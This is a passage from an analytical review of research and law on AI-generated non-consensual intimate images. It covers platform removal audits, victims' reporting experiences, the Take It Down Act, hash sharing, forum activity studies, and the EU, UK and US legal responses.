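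Jiao and colleagues record malicious use as the primary failure and an unrestricted image tool as a contributing one. They argue that controls that depend on the user can't prevent such a case, and recommend that systems check for the consent of the person depicted. Their claim about user controls is too strong, because the users here were schoolchildren and an effective age check might have stopped them, though few nudify sites have one. Controls on the victim's side could not have helped. Checking consent would protect her directly, but only if the app's operator were willing to do it.

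### Other misuse in the incident reports

In 146 incidents in the same collection, the primary failure was that a child relied too heavily on an AI system or that the system's design made it seem too human. One was the death by suicide of a 14-year-old who had spent months talking to a companion chatbot. Jiao and colleagues point out that no single message in such an exchange has to break a rule. A filter on single outputs would therefore miss this kind of harm too.

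The researchers' list of harms to individual children included impersonation, but they assigned it to no incident. This is weak evidence that impersonation is rare, because they could assign only one such harm to each incident, and an impersonation that led to sexual abuse might appear under abuse. The collection also covers only children, so it would exclude an adult who lost money to a fraudster using a cloned voice.

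## Field studies of removal requests and new laws

When a victim finds a fake nude of herself on a website, her first wish is usually to have it taken down. Surveys are a poor way to learn whether websites remove such images, but researchers can test this by posting an image, reporting it and timing the response. Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, ran this test on X when no US federal law required platforms to remove non-consensual intimate imagery.

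### Fifty images and two report forms

Victims could request removal from X through two forms, one under the company's own policy against non-consensual nudity and one under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a federal law that requires platforms to promptly remove material after a valid copyright complaint.

The researchers generated nude images of five women who do not exist and posted all five images from each of ten new X accounts. They reported five accounts' posts through X's nudity form and the other five accounts' posts through its copyright form. The reports on both forms said that the woman did not consent and asked X to remove the image immediately. The researchers then watched the posts for 21 days.

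| | Nudity form | Copyright form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Images reported | 25 | 25 |
| Images removed | 0 | 25 |
| Time to removal | None removed | About 13 to 25 hours, 20.3 on average |
| What happened to the five posting accounts | Nothing | X temporarily suspended all five |

X's own detection had also left all 50 images up for the 10 to 19 days before the reports.

The 25 removals were not independent, because X took down all the images of one woman within minutes of each other. But even if each woman's five images count as a single case, the result that all five cases succeeded with one form and all five failed with the other would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The zero success rate is less certain than the gap between the forms. Five failures in five cases are compatible with a true success rate as high as 45%, since the probability of five failures would then be (1 − 0.45)^5,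 or about 5%.

Differences between the forms may explain some of the gap. In a trial run, X had asked for more information after a short copyright complaint, so the researchers sent longer ones. The nudity form also required official identification, and an invented woman has none, so a real victim might have had more success. The posts averaged only eight views, and X may act faster on an image that is spreading.

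The researchers could not ask X for consent without spoiling the test. Their university's ethics board classed the study as "not regulated" because it had no human subjects. The researchers take this as a sign of how little such boards can guide this kind of work. They ran the faces through facial-recognition and reverse-image searches to make sure they matched no real person, and they did not promote the posts. They chose X partly because it has no volunteer moderators who would have had to see the images. They filed 25 copyright complaints in the names of people who didn't exist, a small addition to the more than 150,000 that X receives in a year.

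Copyright is a poor remedy for most victims of synthetic NCII. Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Law of One's Own* that the law was meant for copyright holders. Whoever takes a photograph owns the copyright, so a woman whose friend took her holiday picture has no claim to it or to the nude her classmate made from it. X's copyright form also asks for her full name and street address, and X passes the complaint on to whoever posted the image.

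### Thirteen people who tried to get images removed

The audit measured how quickly X responded, but not what reporting is like for a victim. For *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 American adults who had experienced NCII, five of them as minors. Most of their cases involved real photographs, but people reporting synthetic images have to fill out many of the same reporting forms.

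The forms often didn't fit what had happened. One person's abuser had stolen erotic photographs, set up an Instagram account impersonating the victim, and run a private website to solicit sex from the victim's followers. The form allowed only one type of complaint, either impersonation, harassment or sexual content. A woman who repeatedly blocked and unblocked the man threatening her found that this prevented her from reporting him. On a different platform, deleting abusive messages also deleted the evidence she needed for a report. A third person no longer had copies of their stolen photographs, so they had to find them on a site full of other victims' images and take screenshots.

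Ten participants said how long they had to keep reporting. For three it was 12 hours or less, and for the other seven it was between several months and three years. Two more were still reporting. These times are probably longer than average, because the researchers recruited partly through an organisation that supports victims and wanted people with a lot of reporting experience. However, they did not interview anyone who had given up before starting.

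### The 48-hour rule

The Take It Down Act became US law in May 2025. It makes publishing nonconsensual intimate images (NCII), including synthetic ones, a federal crime. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. Removing copies would be a change for X, which in the researchers' trial runs removed only the post they had reported, even when the same account had posted the same picture twice.

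Playboy's notice to users, *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)*, asks only for a signature, enough information to find the image, a short statement that the person did not consent, and contact details. The person does not need to own the copyright. The act's removal deadline looks achievable, since X met it for all 25 copyright complaints.

A platform can meet the 48-hour deadline and still remove an image too late to prevent most views. The deadline runs from the victim's report, which may come long after someone posted the image, and the X audit cites research showing that attention to online content peaks within about 30 hours. Later removal still matters, because an employer or a new partner may search for the victim's name years afterward.

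The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the rule and sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May 2026. In September, it asked victims to report platforms that had missed the deadline (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). Neither step shows how often platforms comply.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the X audit since the duty began, although the same design would now test compliance directly. The closest study is *Mapping the Burden* (2026), a white paper on reporting systems that Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab published in June. It calls these systems "opaque, inconsistent, and burdensome for survivors", but it examines how platforms take reports, not how quickly they act on them.

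The EU has no fixed deadline for removal. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They report that 46 women, roughly one in six of the women members, and four men were "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. Most of these members were counted because they were "associated" with it. Only eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online, or about 3% of the women. For another 22 members, the websites showed a biography or portrait beside a link to a nudify tool.

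The same search also found that, for 26 members, results still listed pages from sites that had been shut down, for example after the authorities seized the domain. Removal deadlines don't solve this problem. Shultz and colleagues want search engines to drop a whole domain automatically after a seizure, so that victims don't have to request the removal of each result.

### How victims can share a hash

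A victim can also try to stop an image from spreading before anyone reports it. StopNCII is a free service for adults, and NCMEC runs one for minors called Take It Down, which is separate from the Act of the same name. The victim's phone or computer calculates a hash of the image she selects, and only the hash leaves the device. Participating platforms compare it with the pictures on their services and can remove a match, so she reports the image once and no stranger has to see it unless a match turns up.

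Meta's PDQ software turns a picture into 256 bits. Two unrelated pictures differ in about 128 of them. Platforms usually count two pictures as a match if they differ in 31 or fewer, which allows for a smaller file size or a slight change in brightness. Cropping or mirroring can change far more bits. The X audit's claim that perceptual hashing doesn't withstand edits is right for these larger edits but too strong for small ones.

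Hash sharing works less well for synthetic images than for real ones, because someone with a nudify tool can keep making new pictures. Two fakes made from the same photograph may share enough of the background and pose to match, but a fake made from a different photograph will not. Hashing the original photograph wouldn't reliably catch the fakes and could block a harmless picture. Victims also can't hash fakes they have never seen.

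The biggest gap in hash sharing is that it can't remove images from sites that don't take part. A forum that exists to share these images has no reason to join, and some ignore removal requests altogether. Victims can still use hashes to keep an image off the large platforms where their friends and colleagues are most likely to see it.

### Did a new US law reduce the number of deepfakes?

Removal deals with images that already exist, but a criminal law might also deter people from making them. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, looked for such an effect on three forums after two events in spring 2025. The House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April, and the biggest website for sexual deepfakes closed a week later.

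A simple comparison of posts before and after would be misleading because forums grow and shrink for many reasons. The researchers therefore used a synthetic control, which has nothing to do with synthetic images. They took other pornographic sections of the same forum and found the weighted average that best tracked the deepfake section before the law passed. They then assumed that this average showed what would have happened without the two events:

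Estimated effect = actual weekly posts − weighted average of posts in the comparison sections

To judge whether a gap could be due to chance, the researchers repeated the calculation for each of the 26 comparison sections as if the law had targeted it. If the deepfake section departs further from its prediction than all of them do from theirs, the p-value is 1 ÷ 27, or 0.037.

| Section | Extra posts per week | p-value |
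| --- | --- | --- |
| Forum A, deepfakes | +737 | 0.037 |
| Forum B, "AI-generated" | +103 | 0.020 |
| Forum B, "fakes" | +17 | 0.54 |
| Forum B, "celebrities" | −65 | 0.17 |
| Anonymous imageboard, adult requests | +3,294 | 0.10 |

The deepfake section of forum A gained about 111 newly active contributors a week. On the imageboard, the researchers read a random sample of 1,000 opening posts and found that 86.1% were requests for synthetic non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Most of the targets seemed to be private individuals, such as wives, colleagues and classmates.

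Some of the increase could be users moving from the website that closed, but migration alone might not have raised the total. That site had 48,734 posts over about seven years, an average of roughly 134 a week, and forum A alone gained more than five times as many. Although the closed site may have been busier towards the end, migration is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro say that the law's passage "caused" increases on two of the forums, but their data don't support that. On forum A, the rise began in mid-March, six weeks before the House vote. They suggest that users anticipated the law or were reacting to a British compliance deadline on 16 March. A simpler possible explanation is the rapid improvement of image and video generators in 2025, which would have increased posts in the AI sections but not in the comparison sections, regardless of the law. The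 synthetic control can't separate that effect from the law's, and there might have been even more deepfakes without the law.

The data from the other forums also have limitations. The imageboard was offline from 14 to 25 April, just before the vote, and only nine comparison sections were usable, so the test could not produce a p-value below 0.10. Forum B's "AI-generated" label also covers pictures of invented people, which are not NCII. The two labels closest to NCII showed no clear change.

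The study shows that activity on these forums did not collapse after Congress acted and a major site closed. It doesn't test the 48-hour rule, because the data end in September 2025, eight months before the rule took effect. It also doesn't measure the deterrent effect of prosecutions, which would take longer to appear.

### What the EU has banned

Laws about publishing images don't cover the tools that make them. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a group that campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, used this argument to support a new EU ban, since the Digital Services Act mainly deals with how images spread. The ban, an amendment to the AI Act, took effect on 2 December 2026. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

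The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains the scope of its ban in its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide how courts read a law. A provider may not put a system on the EU market if it intends the system to make NCII or CSAM, or if such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Deployers, the people or organisations that use a system, break the law only if they use it to make such material.

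In the second situation, safeguards are adequate under the recitals if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output, but the recitals set no maximum miss rate. Safeguards must also account for foreseeable ways to bypass them that don't involve "significant technical modification", and the provider must correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

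It is unclear which products would pass. OpenAI's filters missed 3.9% of violating images in one test and 12.5% in another, and a regulator could call either figure adequate or inadequate. "State of the art" implies a comparison with other companies, but most of them publish no miss rates. The word "demonstrably" may help, since it suggests that providers must produce evidence. The European Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

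Applied to cases like those in earlier studies, the recitals suggest these results:

| Case | Does the ban apply? |
| --- | --- |
| A site sold for undressing people in photographs | Yes, because the provider intends it |
| A face-swap app that reliably makes nudes of real people and has no filter | Yes, because the output is foreseeable and safeguards are missing |
| A guarded service with strong filters that occasionally fail | Probably not, if the provider corrects the failures |
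| A real woman edited into a bikini | No, unless the image shows intimate parts or sexual activity |
| A nude of an invented adult | No |

The ban would cover the full nudity that AI Forensics found on Grok's own website and app, but not bikini images, which made up much of what the January 2026 estimates of Grok's output on X counted as sexualised.

Open-weight models are another difficult case. The recitals say that corrective measures should take account of how a provider released a system, such as through an open-source release. They don't say whether a short round of further training counts as a "significant technical modification". If it does, a developer could comply by releasing a model with safeguards that anyone can train away in less than an hour.

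The ban also can't recall models that people have already downloaded. *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), from the international hotline network INHOPE, adds that banning a system doesn't remove the material already online. A nudify service based outside the EU breaks the law if it offers its product in the EU, but a regulator may struggle to find and fine an anonymous operator. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so a student who makes a nude image of a classmate at home would probably be subject only to national criminal law, if any law applies.

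Enforcement should be simpler for the largest companies. The Commission itself supervises AI systems built into very large platforms, which would include Grok on X. It will start with the risk assessments that these platforms already have to write, but X did not assess Grok in any of its first three.

### Tools, makers and private possession

Britain has gone further than the EU in punishing individuals. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 criminalises possessing a tool made or adapted for generating CSAM, which could include an altered model on a home computer that product regulators would never see. A separate law has made it an offence in England and Wales since February 2026 to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without their consent, even if the maker never shares it. In January 2026, ministers also said they would use the bill that became the Crime and Policing Act to criminalise supplying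 tools designed to make such images.

An offence based on what a tool is designed for works well against a nudify site that advertises what it does, but less well against a face-swap app, because the supplier can say the app was meant for jokes. The EU's second situation addresses that defence because it depends on what the app foreseeably produces, not on how the company describes it.

American law gives more protection to private possession. In United States v. Anderegg, federal prosecutors in Wisconsin accused a man of using Stable Diffusion to make obscene images of children who didn't exist and sending some to a teenage boy. In February 2025, the district judge dismissed the charge of possessing the images, relying on Stanley v. Georgia, a 1969 Supreme Court decision that protects the possession of obscene material in one's home. He let the charges of producing the images, distributing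 them, and sending obscene material to a minor go ahead. The government appealed the dismissal.

The ruling matters most for images of wholly invented children, where it has the odd result that someone could be prosecuted for making an image but not for keeping it. The Supreme Court has allowed states to punish private possession of abuse images of real children, because making those images harms a child. Federal law also treats an image altered to show an identifiable child as CSAM, so the ruling would not protect someone who made a sexual image from a pupil's school photograph.

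### Free expression and wrongful removal

Laws against these images can also restrict lawful speech. In July 2026, xAI sued to block a Minnesota law against nudification technology. Mike Masnick of Techdirt condemns nudify apps and Grok's role in undressing people, but argues that the law is so broad that it is plainly unconstitutional. His objection doesn't rule out a narrower law.

EU lawmakers tried to answer such objections in the text of their ban on NCII. The ban covers only realistic images of identifiable people who have not explicitly consented, and it excludes cartoons and medical uses. It requires general-purpose tools to have reasonable safeguards, not perfect ones. These limits protect much art and satire, but they also leave the bikini pictures outside the ban.

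Removal duties also create a risk that platforms will delete lawful pictures. A platform that misses the 48-hour deadline may face a fine, but the Take It Down Act protects it from liability if it removes a lawful picture in good faith, so its safest course is to delete whatever anyone reports. People could exploit this to silence a critic or a sex worker who posts her own pictures. According to Qiwei and colleagues, two 2018 US laws against online sex trafficking had already led many platforms to ban or restrict legal sexual content. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite research that found more sex advertisements and more visitors on offshore sites within months.

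The X audit offers some evidence for this worry, although its researchers use it to argue for a removal law. X deleted 25 images and suspended five accounts because of copyright complaints from women who did not exist. Its legal duty led X to act quickly on the complaints without requiring it to check who had sent them.

Supporters of the deadline can reply that removing a lawful picture is a less serious mistake than leaving an abusive one up. A platform can restore the lawful picture within days, but nobody can retrieve the abusive one after strangers have copied it. This is a good reason to hide a reported image before examining the complaint, but it does not justify suspending the account at the same time, because someone who earns a living from her own pictures loses income until the suspension ends.
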